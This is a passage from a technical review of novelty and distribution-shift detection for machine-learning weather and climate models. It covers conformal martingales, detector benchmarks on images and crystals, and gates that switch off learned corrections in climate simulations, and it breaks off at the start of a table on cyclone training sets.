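A warming climate is harder to handle, because new days no longer follow the distribution the calibration data came from. If scores follow a normal distribution and warming shifts them up by half a standard deviation, a cutoff meant for a 5% false alarm rate flags 12.6% of ordinary days. One meant for 0.1% flags 0.48%, nearly five times the intended rate. These flags are technically correct, since the distribution has changed, but they are of little use if the model still forecasts slightly warmer days well.

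Giving calibration examples unequal weights can help. The method in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) learns the weights from the data to keep false alarm rates close to their targets over time. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that no weighting can make up for conditions entirely missing from the calibration data, as with a gray swan. Even under a mild artificial shift, weighting reduced the median share of anomalies found from 9.9% to 8.1% with the correct weights and to 5.2% with estimated weights.

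Recalibrating on recent years is simpler, but once the calibration set contains the new extremes, the detector stops flagging similar days. The false alarm rate then looks right again, even if the prediction model has never trained on such days.

### Monitoring a stream

Gradual change is easier to detect in a long run of inputs than in any one of them. The software paper *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) distinguishes p-values, which identify unusual observations, from conformal martingales, which test whether a stream as a whole still behaves as before. A martingale works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on small p-values. One simple version multiplies the wealth after each input:

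$$M_t = \prod_{j=1}^{t} \varepsilon\, p_j^{\,\varepsilon - 1}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1.$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform, as they are for an exchangeable stream with random tie-breaking, each factor averages 1 and the gambler can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. An alarm set to go off at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the monitor runs. By contrast, a detector that checks four inputs a day at a false alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 15 false alarms in ten years.

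With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, so two in a row at the start bring it to 25, which is above the threshold of 20 and raises the alarm. A p-value of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 0.71. After ten of those, the wealth is down to 0.03, and it then takes five p-values of 0.01 to reach the threshold. A monitor that has run for years without an alarm could therefore react very slowly.

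Detection is also delayed because the classical version ranks each input among all earlier ones. After a change, inputs from the new kind of weather join the comparison set, so that weather soon looks normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) keeps a fixed reference set instead and restores the guarantee by computing the exact probabilities of the next rank given the earlier ones.

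Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, also use a fixed reference set, and they address the lost wealth as well by dividing the initial money among many gamblers who start betting at different times. A gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no method with the same guarantee can avoid that growth. In tests on simulated data and corrupted photographs, when the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, their monitor detected it two to five times faster than earlier monitors.

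These guarantees all require exchangeability or independence, which forecast errors lack. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a classical conformal martingale on the errors of forecasts for five data streams, one of them weather, while a filter corrected the forecasts as new observations arrived. If the errors had been exchangeable, at most 9 of the 180 runs would have raised an alarm on average, but all 180 did. Some of the streams may have changed over time, so some of the alarms may have been correct.

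One cause of false alarms is overlap between successive forecasts. In a simulation with no change to detect, each forecast covered 96 steps, so successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. This overlap alone raised the number of runs with alarms from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. Using only every 96th score removed the overlap and restored the guarantee in the simplest version of the simulation. On the real streams, it cut the share of sequences with alarms from more than 60% to under 5%. A weather service that issues a ten-day forecast every six hours has the same problem, since successive forecasts share 39 of their 40 target times. Scoring one forecast every ten days would remove the overlap but leave the monitor with about 36 scores a year.

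## How well detectors do in tests

Researchers need novel inputs to measure a detector's miss rate. They usually take inputs from other datasets and treat them as novel, so published scores depend on which datasets they chose.

### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark begins with one familiar dataset and a model trained on it. Researchers then choose several other datasets, score them together with held-out familiar examples, and compute an AUROC for each. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, used ImageNet as the familiar dataset and eight novel ones in four groups:

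| Group | Novel images |
|---|---|
| Near | Two sets of object categories that resemble ImageNet's |
| Far | Nature photographs, textures, and general photographs of other things |
| Extreme | Handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing |
| Synthetic | Artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor |

The detectors in this test did not train on novel images, but Krumpl and colleagues used some to tune the detectors that have adjustable settings. Someone who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect could not do that, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

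"Near" and "far" have no agreed measure. Researchers mostly call a novelty near if it is hard to detect, and assume that it is hard because it resembles the training data. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a case where a closer resemblance made novelties easier to detect. They trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions, then tested whether detectors flagged ink markings on the skin. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black, although red ink looks more like a lesion. Most of the 40 detectors they tested did worse when an unfamiliar object differed in color from the region the network had learned to use. Their explanation is that color already varies a lot among familiar images, so the Mahalanobis distance gives it little weight.

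The borrowed datasets can also include images that aren't novel. *Decodable but Not Detectable* cites a 2023 check of datasets often used as novel inputs for ImageNet models, which found that in some of them more than half of the images showed objects from ImageNet's own categories. When a detector correctly accepts one of these images, the benchmark counts it as a miss.

A detector's average score depends on the mix of datasets it is tested on. Suppose detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 on far novelties and 0.60 on near ones, while detector B has 0.80 on both. A averages 0.86 over three far datasets and one near one, but 0.69 over three near datasets and one far one, while B averages 0.80 either way.

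Good results on the novelties chosen for a test need not carry over to others. Any detector that accepts 95% of familiar inputs accepts some region of input space, and it will miss every novelty inside that region, whatever it scored on other datasets. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites proofs that nobody can learn to detect novelties in general without assuming something about how they relate to the familiar data. A benchmark is therefore better for ruling detectors out than for certifying them. If a detector misses sensor faults in a test, that is definite evidence of a weakness, but if it catches them, its user still has to argue that the next novelty will be similar.

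### One network, 56 ways of training it

Krumpl and colleagues tested whether a more accurate classifier also makes a better novelty detector, as researchers often assume. They ran 21 detectors on each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. For example, some versions were trained on distorted or blended pictures, and others on pictures altered to fool the network (adversarial training).

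Detection improved with a network's classification accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the low-accuracy networks had gone through adversarial training, so the rise may reflect that method rather than accuracy itself. The decline is statistically clear, but so small that accuracy above that level is nearly useless for predicting how well a network will support a detector.

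Performance fell much more for some detectors than for others. SCALE and ReAct, which adjust the network's internal activations before computing a score, were among the worst affected. Training methods that raise accuracy often change those activations, for instance by narrowing the range of the largest logits. Both detectors were close to their best on the original network, and Krumpl and colleagues suspect that researchers had developed them on it and fitted them to its quirks.

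No detector was best in every test. SCALE had the best average rank, but it was only 5.15 out of 21. The combination of detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Whether the novelties were near, far, extreme or synthetic explained the largest share, 34%.

The study also separated novelty from error. For three detectors, it measured how well the score distinguished wrong classifications from right ones on familiar images, and how well it distinguished novel images from familiar ones of each kind:

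| Score | Wrong vs. right, familiar only | Novel vs. rightly classified | Novel vs. wrongly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM uses feature statistics from many layers, shallow to deep. It detects novel images equally well whether or not the network classifies the familiar ones correctly, but it is no better than chance at finding mistakes on familiar images. The maximum softmax probability is good at finding mistakes, but it often fails to distinguish hard familiar images from novel ones. Someone who wants to know when to distrust a prediction could reasonably prefer the maximum softmax probability, even though it does worse on the novelty benchmark.

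### Small covariate shifts

Krumpl and colleagues studied semantic shift, whereas unusual weather is a covariate shift. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tested detectors on four collections that keep ImageNet's classes but change the pictures. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection process with new photographs, and GenImage consists of AI-generated pictures. ImageNet-C adds blur, noise and similar damage, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sketches and other renderings. The first two count as small shifts. These are the AUROCs:

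| Score | ImageNet-V2 | GenImage | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.575 | 0.592 | 0.747 | 0.670 |
| Energy | 0.543 | 0.532 | 0.737 | 0.725 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.751 | 0.860 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.583 | 0.595 | 0.750 | 0.860 |
| Supervised detector | 0.906 | 0.929 | 0.777 | 0.720 |

The first four detectors were barely better than guessing on the small shifts. Part of the difficulty can be unavoidable. If familiar and shifted inputs are equally common, even the best possible classifier makes errors at a rate of

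$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \lVert P - Q \rVert_{TV}\right),$$

where the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a distance of 0.2, the best classifier is wrong 40% of the time.

The supervised detector in the last row did well on the same small shifts, so that limit does not explain the failures here. Gabetni and colleagues did even better, averaging an AUROC of 0.979 on the two small shifts, with a method that learns from familiar images plus an unlabeled pool in which half of the images are shifted. The images therefore contain usable differences, but a detector needs examples to learn which ones matter. Those examples also have to show the right kind of shift. When the researchers trained on one shift and tested on the others, the average AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.81.

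An undetected small shift does harm only if it makes the model's predictions worse. The ImageNet comparison did not examine whether predictions got worse, but a materials science benchmark did.

### Detectors on models of crystals

In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict a physical property of a crystal, such as its refractive index, from its atomic structure. These networks output quantities instead of classes. For each test, Yu and colleagues divided the crystals by a simple rule, such as whether they contain oxygen or whether they have a cubic structure. They trained the network on the larger group and treated the smaller one as novel. They tested 264 combinations of five properties, four network designs and 15 rules, after dropping groups that were too small.

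All 15 detectors were close to random guessing at flagging novel crystals. The best, which finds the training example whose features point in the most similar direction, had a mean AUROC of 0.531, where 0.5 is chance level. The one-class support vector machine scored 0.496. The detectors typically missed 93% to 95% of novel crystals at a cutoff that accepted 95% of familiar ones, and random guessing would miss 95%.

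To find out why, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the features of both familiar and novel crystals. A probe has seen the novelties and could not serve as a real detector, but it shows whether the features contain the information at all. The linear probe averaged only 0.543. The results differed by property:

| Property | Average detector | Best detector | Linear probe |
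|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.522 | 0.569 | 0.599 |
| Shear modulus (resistance to twisting) | 0.524 | 0.560 | 0.600 |
| Bulk modulus (resistance to compression) | 0.504 | 0.505 | 0.494 |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Vibration frequency | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.499 |

For refractive index and shear modulus, Yu and colleagues conclude that the features contain a signal that the detectors miss. For the other three properties, they conclude that the network never encoded the difference, so no detector that reads its features could find it. One physical reason is that refractive index depends strongly on which elements a crystal contains, so a network must keep track of them to predict it. Bulk modulus depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, which a network can estimate while discarding other details.

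The evidence for an unextracted signal is weaker than the averages make it seem. The probe clearly beat chance in only 16 of 56 tests on refractive index and 16 of 60 on shear modulus, though it was almost perfect in some of those. The "unextracted signal" label also depends on comparing the probe with the average detector. The best detector comes within 0.05 of the probe for both properties, so comparing the probe with that detector instead would make the cause "mixed" under the benchmark's rule.

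Despite the detectors' poor scores, their failure to flag novel crystals did no harm for predictions of bulk modulus and formation energy. The crystals were novel by the benchmark's rule, but all four network designs had average errors on them within 3% of those on familiar crystals. For shear modulus, errors were a quarter to a third higher on the novel crystals.

Detection was also better where predictions had deteriorated more. Among the 153 settings with larger errors on novel crystals, a doubling of the error ratio was associated with an increase of about 0.18 in the best detector's AUROC, and the error ratio explained 45% of the variation. The one-class machine showed almost no such relationship. The best detector's AUROC averaged only 0.549 across those 153 settings, because in most of them the errors had grown only a little. Nobody can use the relationship to decide in advance whether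 to trust a detector, because computing the errors requires the true answers.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to discard the predictions with the most suspicious scores. On a scale where 0 is discarding at random and 1 is discarding the worst predictions first, eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. Discarding by score therefore helped modestly, even though the scores were nearly useless for identifying novel crystals.

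MOOD tested only detectors that use a network's features. It did not test ensembles, other uncertainty estimates, or detectors run directly on the crystal data. Some of its tests could be trivial for that last group. For example, when nitrogen compounds are the novelty, no training crystal contains nitrogen, so a bounding box on the raw composition would flag every novel crystal and no familiar one.

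### Finding a thin familiar region

The nitrogen example has the same structure as the haystack test in *phepy*, in which one variable is constant. In both, the training data don't vary in one direction, and a detector has to flag any input that deviates in that direction. Of the detectors that Krumbiegel and colleagues compared, only the Gaussian process and the autoencoder with a Mahalanobis error did this well.

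The autoencoder probably succeeds because each variable's error is divided by its typical error in training. It reconstructs the constant variable almost perfectly in training, so the divisor is close to zero and a small deviation produces a very large score. The plain Mahalanobis distance should also be sensitive to such deviations, but its formula has to be modified when a variable is constant, and a common modification, the pseudo-inverse, ignores that variable. The plain distance may have failed for this reason rather than because of the number of dimensions.

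Krumbiegel and colleagues also tried inventing novel inputs and training a classifier to separate them from familiar ones. Random noise failed on the haystack because the invented points overlapped with real data. A better method starts from a familiar input and moves it in the direction that most increases a detector's error. If the step is too long, the classifier learns a loose boundary, and if it is too short, the invented points mix with familiar ones. They therefore adjusted the step during training according to whether the classifier still accepted familiar inputs, which produced points very close to the true boundary. However, they computed the direction from the ideal detector for each toy problem, which nobody has for real data.

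Their test on simulated aerosols, tiny particles suspended in air, is one of the few on atmospheric data. The autoencoder separated novel cases from familiar ones almost perfectly, but the task was easy. The cases known for certain to be novel were random numbers in which every variable was independent, whereas real aerosol variables depend on each other. Training with invented novel cases, given less weight where they overlapped with real data, largely corrected the detector's tendency to flag too many familiar cases, though it slightly reduced separation.

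### From images and crystals to weather fields

No published benchmark appears to compare a range of detectors on weather fields. The closest is the humidity test in which Raonić and colleagues compared several scores from one diffusion model, using data from other continents as the novel inputs. They note that almost all research on OOD detection concerns image classification, with very little on the numerical predictions common in science.

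Some of the image results probably carry over to weather models. If a detector's rank changes when the same network is trained differently, it could change at least as much between ResNet-50 and a weather model. A weather service would therefore have to test detectors on its own model.

Detectors may work better on weather models than the materials results suggest. A network that reduces a crystal to one number can discard most of its input, whereas a weather model has to output the next state of the whole atmosphere. By the reasoning of Yu and colleagues, its features should retain temperature, wind and humidity everywhere, because it needs them all. But that information may still be hard to extract. A record-hot day in one region changes only a small part of the global state, much like the small covariate shifts that detectors missed in images.

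Climate change itself shows how a shift can be obvious in bulk and nearly invisible in single cases. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, compared global monthly averages from ERA5 for 1979–1988 with those of later periods up to 2025. They used temperature, precipitation, water vapor and the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, and measured the difference between two periods by the energy distance,

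$$2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y' \rVert,$$

where *X* and *X*′ are random months from one period and *Y* and *Y*′ from the other. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The evidence for a shift grew stronger with each later period.

That comparison uses many months at once, while a novelty detector has to judge one input at a time. Suppose a variable follows a bell curve and warming raises its average by half a standard deviation. With 120 independent months from each period, the averages differ by 3.9 standard errors, which is very strong evidence of change. But a detector that uses that variable to score single months has an AUROC of only 0.64.

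Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also suggest using the seasons as an easy source of unfamiliar weather. They trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly precipitation from three other variables, using only data from the cooler season, and tested them on the warmer one. They then trained the same designs on data from 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, designs that performed better under the change of season also performed better under the change of climate.

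This was a test of prediction models, but the same split could be used to benchmark detectors. A researcher could train a weather model on winters, treat spring as a near novelty and summer as a far one, and compare each detector's flags with the model's forecast errors. This benchmark would use real atmospheric states and need no new data. It would still be easier than the problem forecasters face, because summer warms a whole hemisphere, while a record heatwave may cover only a few hundred kilometers of an otherwise ordinary weather map.

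## Switching off a learned correction inside a climate model

Researchers can also judge a detector without labeling any inputs as novel themselves, by letting it act on a running simulation and checking whether the simulated climate improves. Sanford, Kwa and colleagues (2022) did this in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, using a climate model that a neural network corrects at every time step. In 2023 the same team published a longer study with more runs, after fixing a software error that had distorted the first results.

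### The correction and the gate

Most climate models divide the atmosphere into columns 50 to 200 kilometers wide. Thunderstorms are much smaller, so the models represent them with approximate formulas, called parameterizations, which introduce lasting errors. A model with a 3-kilometer grid can simulate large storms directly, but simulating many years with it takes too much computing power. The team used one year of output from such a fine model to train a neural network to correct a coarse model.

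The coarse model was a version of FV3GFS, an American weather model, with a grid spacing of about 200 kilometers. It has 13,824 columns, each with 79 levels between the ground and the top of the atmosphere. To produce training examples, the team ran it for a year while constantly pulling it toward the fine model. If *x*ᵢ is the state of column *i*, the pull was

$$y_i = \frac{x_{\text{fine},i} - x_i}{\tau}, \qquad \tau = 3 \text{ hours},$$

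so a layer that was 1.5°C too cold received 0.5°C of warming per hour. The network learned to predict this pull from the column itself and from its sunlight, surface height and latitude. It can then supply the pull when there is no fine model to follow. The training set held 2.8 million columns from January 2020 to January 2021. One version of the network corrects temperature and humidity, and another also corrects the winds.

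With a novelty detector added, each column changes according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(X,t) + \eta(x_i)\, g(x_i, \varphi_i).$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the coarse model's own physics, which depends on the state *X* of the whole atmosphere. The learned correction is *g*, and φᵢ stands for sunlight, height and latitude. The detector η equals 1 for a familiar column and 0 for a novel one. A flag therefore switches off the correction in one column for one time step, while the physics keeps running. Few detectors have such a good fallback, since the physics is a complete model without the correction.

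The main detector is a one-class support vector machine that takes the 79 temperatures and 79 humidities of an atmospheric column as input. Its cutoff is the lowest familiarity score in the training data, so it flags no training columns. It flags 2.6% of the columns held out from other periods of the same year.

The true false alarm rate is probably higher, because one year of data cannot include every state the fine model would produce. The team warned that the detector might therefore flag valid states and suppress corrections that would have helped. Testing on held-out columns from the same year can't measure how often that happens.

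The detector doesn't use winds as input, even when the network corrects them, so it doesn't flag a column with ordinary temperature and humidity but very unusual winds. The team left winds out to save computing time, because the detector has to compare each column with about 16,000 support vectors. Even without winds, the detector roughly doubled the time per step.

### How a bad correction makes itself worse

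A network that does well on stored data can still ruin a simulation, because its output at one step changes its input at the next. In a hypothetical example, the largest temperature error in the training data is 5°C, and the network has learned to cool any column that is too warm by less than that. Beyond 5°C its behavior is arbitrary, and in this case it adds heat. A column that is 4°C too warm therefore recovers, but one that is 6°C too warm gets warmer at every step and moves further from the training data. If a detector switches the correction off at 6°C, the model's physics may bring the column's temperature back down.

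To look for this feedback, the team first applied the detector to simulations that had run without the detector. One used the coarse model with no learned correction. Two others used networks that corrected winds as well as temperature and humidity. These networks differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights for training. The team had picked the seeds with the largest and smallest errors in precipitable water, the total mass of water vapor above each square meter.

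For about two months, both corrected runs had fewer novel columns than the uncorrected one, especially in the tropics. But from March onward, the tropics in both corrected runs drifted away from the training data. After 16 weeks, the run with the worse seed had about twice as many novel columns as either of the others. Three runs are too few to establish cause and effect, but the feedback would produce this pattern.

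The detector also flagged about a quarter of the columns in the uncorrected run, even though its physics had no learned component. The coarse model had become moister than the fine one within a few days and then settled into a slightly different climate, so the flagged columns weren't necessarily rare weather. A flag here means only that a column looks unlike the fine model's output.

### Results of the year-long runs

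The team then ran the coarse model for a year with the detector switching the correction on and off. They measured error on maps of the yearly average:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\sum_i a_i \left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( \hat{s}_i^{(t)} - s_{\text{fine},i}^{(t)} \big) \right)^2},$$

where *ŝ* is the simulated quantity, *s*fine is its value in the fine model and *a*ᵢ is the share of the Earth's surface that column *i* covers. The average over time comes before the square, so opposite errors cancel. A place that is 5°C too warm for half the year and 5°C too cold for the other half counts as perfect. A low error therefore indicates a good average climate, which is compatible with poor simulation of individual heatwaves or storms.

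The table gives averages over four random seeds for every setup with a learned correction. The 850 hPa pressure level lies about 1.5 kilometers above sea level and the 200 hPa level about 12 kilometers.

| Setup | Columns flagged | 200 hPa temperature (K) | 850 hPa temperature (K) | Precipitation (mm/day) | Precipitable water (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 2.48 | 2.09 | 1.78 | 2.79 |
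| Correction without winds | – | 2.50 | 1.97 | 1.52 | 3.97 |
| Correction with winds | – | 3.30 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 3.40 |
| With winds, bounding box on temperature | 0.6% | 3.04 | 1.29 | 1.36 | 3.28 |
| With winds, one-class machine on temperature | 5.0% | 2.84 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| With winds, one-class machine on temperature and humidity | 20.6% | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 2.38 |

Without a detector, the wind-corrected model was more accurate than the uncorrected one near the ground but less accurate at 200 hPa and in precipitable water. The detector that uses temperature and humidity removed both disadvantages. It cut the 200 hPa error by 62% and the precipitable-water error by 30%, and left the 850 hPa error almost unchanged.

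Much of the gain came from better results for the seeds that had performed badly. The standard deviation across seeds fell from 0.49 to 0.05 K at 200 hPa and from 0.73 to 0.37 kg/m² for precipitable water. This helps in practice because developers can't tell from single-step tests which seed will drift in a long run.

The temperature-only detector failed even though the largest error was in temperature. With the worst seed, the upper atmosphere became 5 to 10 K too warm within 16 weeks, but temperature varies so much with the weather that the detector still accepted most of these columns. Adding humidity produced far more flags, mainly in the tropics, and the warm bias then shrank even far outside the tropics. The team guesses that the detector changed how tropical storms behaved and that the effects spread.

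They also concluded from the bounding box's weak results that a detector needs a tighter boundary around the data. The table gives limited support for this, because the box and the one-class machine differ little when both use only temperature, and no run applied the box to humidity. Adding humidity may have mattered more than the shape of the boundary.

The study's closest test of extremes is rainfall. The uncorrected model produced too many days of very heavy rain, and the model corrected without a detector produced too few. With the detector on temperature and humidity, rainfall frequencies were closer to the fine model's, up to more than 100 millimeters a day. The comparison is of how often heavy rain falls across the globe, so a storm in the wrong place or month would still count as correct.

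### Varying the detector

In further runs, the team varied the kernel width and the cutoff. Results depended mainly on the share of columns the detector flagged, and different combinations that flagged the same share did about equally well. Temperature was most accurate when the detector flagged about 20% of columns, and precipitable water when it flagged about 60%.

The team considered a detector unacceptable if it flagged more than 5% of held-out columns, and every cutoff strict enough to flag 60% of columns in the simulation exceeded that limit. Precipitable water therefore improved most when the detector also switched off corrections in many familiar columns. Novelty probably can't explain that improvement, because the uncorrected model simulated precipitable water better than the corrected one, so switching off the correction often helped in itself.

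The main result is open to doubt because the uncorrected model was too cold in parts of the upper atmosphere and the corrected one was too warm. A mixture of the two could beat both simply because their errors cancel. None of the reported runs switched off the correction in a random fifth of the columns, which would have separated the benefit of choosing the right columns from the benefit of correcting less. Some evidence suggests that the choice mattered. In the first 16 weeks, the share of novel columns was about half as large when the detector switched off the correction as when it only flagged columns, which is consistent with it interrupting the feedback.

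Sanford and colleagues had also tested gentler gates in 2022. An on-off gate creates sharp edges on the map, because corrections are often strongest in columns that are nearly novel, right beside columns where the correction is off. One alternative lowered η steadily from 1 to 0 as the familiarity score *z*, measured from the cutoff, fell from ζ to −ζ:

$$\eta = \frac{z + \zeta}{2\zeta}.$$

The maps became smoother, but accuracy hardly changed. The 850 hPa temperature error fell from 1.58 K with the on-off gate to between 1.45 and 1.53 K with three such ramps, while the error in precipitable water rose slightly.

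### The upside-down winds

In the 2022 paper, the wind-corrected model crashed after 38 days when temperatures high above the equator rose sharply, and adding a detector prevented the crash. The detectors flagged 36% to 51% of columns in the wind-corrected runs. The most aggressive detector gave the best results, and Sanford and colleagues concluded that novelty detection made it possible to correct winds safely.

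The team later found that their software had applied the wind corrections upside down. Two parts of the coarse model number the levels in opposite directions, so the correction meant for the lowest level went to the highest, and so on through the column. The same mistake had affected several earlier studies. After the fix, the wind-corrected model ran for a full year without crashing, even without the detector. The team also faded out the learned corrections over the top 25 levels, where before they had only dropped the top three, and this further reduced drift. Both changes left less for the detector to improve.

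The crash still shows that some detectors react earlier than others. The bounding box and a one-class machine with a wide kernel kept the faulty model running, but they reacted only after the tropics had warmed. The warm bias then persisted, and they flagged nearly every column at the equator. A one-class machine with a narrower kernel flagged the first signs of warming and prevented the bias, so it could leave the correction on near the equator much of the time.

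A detector can also hide a bug, as this one did. The flawed run, in which the detector flagged half of the columns, had a precipitable-water error of 2.37 kg/m², about the same as the repaired model's later average of 2.38. The error maps showed little sign of a problem. The share of flagged columns was a clearer warning, because it was far higher than columns resembling the training data would produce.

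### Compound parameterization

The idea of falling back on physics is older. Krasnopolsky, Fox-Rabinovitz and colleagues (2008) called it compound parameterization in *Neural network approach for robust and fast calculation of physical processes*. Their network was an emulator, a copy of the part of a climate model that calculates how sunlight heats the air. It ran about 20 times faster than the original.

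A second network learned to predict the emulator's error in each column from the same inputs. Wherever the predicted error exceeded 0.5 K per day, the climate model ran the original scheme instead. This second network targets errors directly, as Guérin and colleagues later recommended for detectors in general. It was easy to train because the original scheme can compute the correct output for any input.

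On more than 100,000 test columns, predicted and actual errors had a correlation of 0.87. The gate reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.17 K per day, but it cut the largest underestimate of heating from 46.1 to 9.2 K per day. In 50-year simulations, the original scheme usually replaced the emulator in only 0.05% to 0.1% of columns, so the model kept nearly all of its speed. The gate also eliminated a burst around the 24th year of one simulation, during which the emulator's errors had doubled.

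The fallback rate is hundreds of times lower than the 20.6% in the 2023 study, and the two gates served different purposes. The emulator was accurate almost everywhere, so its gate had to catch only rare failures, while the learned correction could push a whole region into unfamiliar states. Krasnopolsky and colleagues expected the rare failures in the "far corners" of the input space, where extreme events lie and training data is scarce. Their error network learns from similar data, so it may also be wrong there.

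For a model of ocean waves, they used a different check, in which an inverse network tried to reconstruct the emulator's input from its output. If the reconstruction was poor, the model ran the original calculation instead. Without this check, errors accumulated until the simulated waves no longer resembled the training data, and they had not grown after 24 hours of strong wind. With the check, the waves grew realistically, and a stricter cutoff brought them closer to the results of the full calculation. The test covered only one simple case of waves under a steady wind.

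Krasnopolsky and colleagues also suggested saving every case in which the original scheme took over and retraining the emulator on them, which would add training data where it is missing. They didn't test this, but *Using Machine Learning for Model Physics* (2020) recommends the same procedure for a changing climate.

Later tests of compound parameterization used a weather model. In *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator* (2021), the test cases included extreme floods, and the version with the lowest error used cloud cover to estimate the emulator's uncertainty. A follow-up, *Effects of cloud microphysics on the universal performance*, changed the formulas for how droplets and ice form in clouds, giving the emulator inputs from 14 schemes that were not used in its training. In a simulated line of thunderstorms, its errors were 8.6% to 41.3% larger with these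 schemes than with the one used in training. A compound parameterization reduced the errors by 26.5% to 50.4%.

### A network that rates its own confidence

Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, built a gradual gate for the climate model ICON. Their network replaces the formulas for convection, the rising and sinking air in clouds and storms. It learned from a different climate model, so ICON's columns were unfamiliar from the start. Along with each prediction, it estimates its own error, and the gate converts this estimate into a percentile *q* of the estimates on validation data. The weight of the network is then

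$$\lambda = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \le p_0 \\ \dfrac{p_1 - q}{p_1 - p_0} & \text{if } p_0 < q < p_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } q \ge p_1, \end{cases}$$

and ICON's conventional scheme gets the remaining 1 − λ. With *p*₀ = 10 and *p*₁ = 60, the network has full control up to the 10th percentile of estimated error, half at the 35th and none above the 60th.

The average weight in ICON was 0.67, compared with the 0.35 expected if its columns had resembled the validation data. The network therefore predicted smaller errors in an unfamiliar model than on data like its training set. Heuer and colleagues suspect overconfidence, though ICON may have had fewer difficult columns. They acknowledge that the separate detector of Sanford and colleagues might be more reliable outside the training data, though harder to use. The network's confidence was lowest in moist, unstable tropical air, where training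 examples were few and convection is hard to predict anyway, so confidence can't be treated as a measure of novelty.

In one-year runs, the mixed scheme's error in average rainfall by latitude was 0.387 mm per day, compared with 0.491 for the conventional scheme and 0.600 for a network without the gate. Over 20 years, the mixed scheme's error was 0.380 and the conventional scheme's was 0.382, so most of the advantage disappeared. Some decline was likely because Heuer and colleagues had chosen this mixed scheme for its low rainfall error in the one-year runs.

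The gate did not keep the model stable either. The original runs failed after 1.5 to 3 years. Heuer and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the inputs during training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes. Runs with the retrained network lasted 20 years with or without the gate.

A gate may also complicate the study of climate change. As the simulated climate warms, the network's confidence may fall, and the model may rely more on the conventional scheme. The network and the conventional scheme have different biases, as Heuer and colleagues point out, so part of the simulated change could come from switching between them.

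### Making the learned part safer

Developers can also try to prevent the failures a gate is supposed to catch. *Robustness of Neural Network Emulations of Radiative Transfer Parameterizations* (2021) lists several ways to stabilize such models, including physical constraints, a wider search over network designs and random forests. A newer approach is to train the network while it is connected to the rest of the model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes one such model, NeuralGCM, whose learned parts can be trained directly against satellite observations.

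Warmer climates are a hard test for any of these methods. *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (2024) concludes that it is harder for a network to handle an unseen climate and stay stable inside a model at the same time than to do either alone. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025), however, cites a network that did both. Trained only on present-day sea temperatures, it ran stably for a decade with seas 4°C warmer and accurately reproduced the response of extreme rainfall. A strict novelty gate might have switched that network off in many columns where it was right.

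According to *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin Schmidt, 2026), models that combine physics with learned parts are still mostly experimental, partly because the learned parts blow up or return nonsense more often than conventional formulas do.

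## How AI weather models perform on events absent from their training data

Unlike climate models with learned corrections, most AI weather models have no conventional physics to fall back on when a detector flags an input. How serious a flag is therefore depends on how well the model forecasts unfamiliar weather. Some researchers have tested this by removing one kind of storm from the training data, retraining the model and having it forecast that kind of storm. Others have compared AI and physics-based forecasts of record-breaking weather.

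### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, retrained FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its center, which is lower in stronger storms. From the ERA5 data for 1979–2015, they made five training sets:

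| Training set | Global weather states removed |
|---|---|
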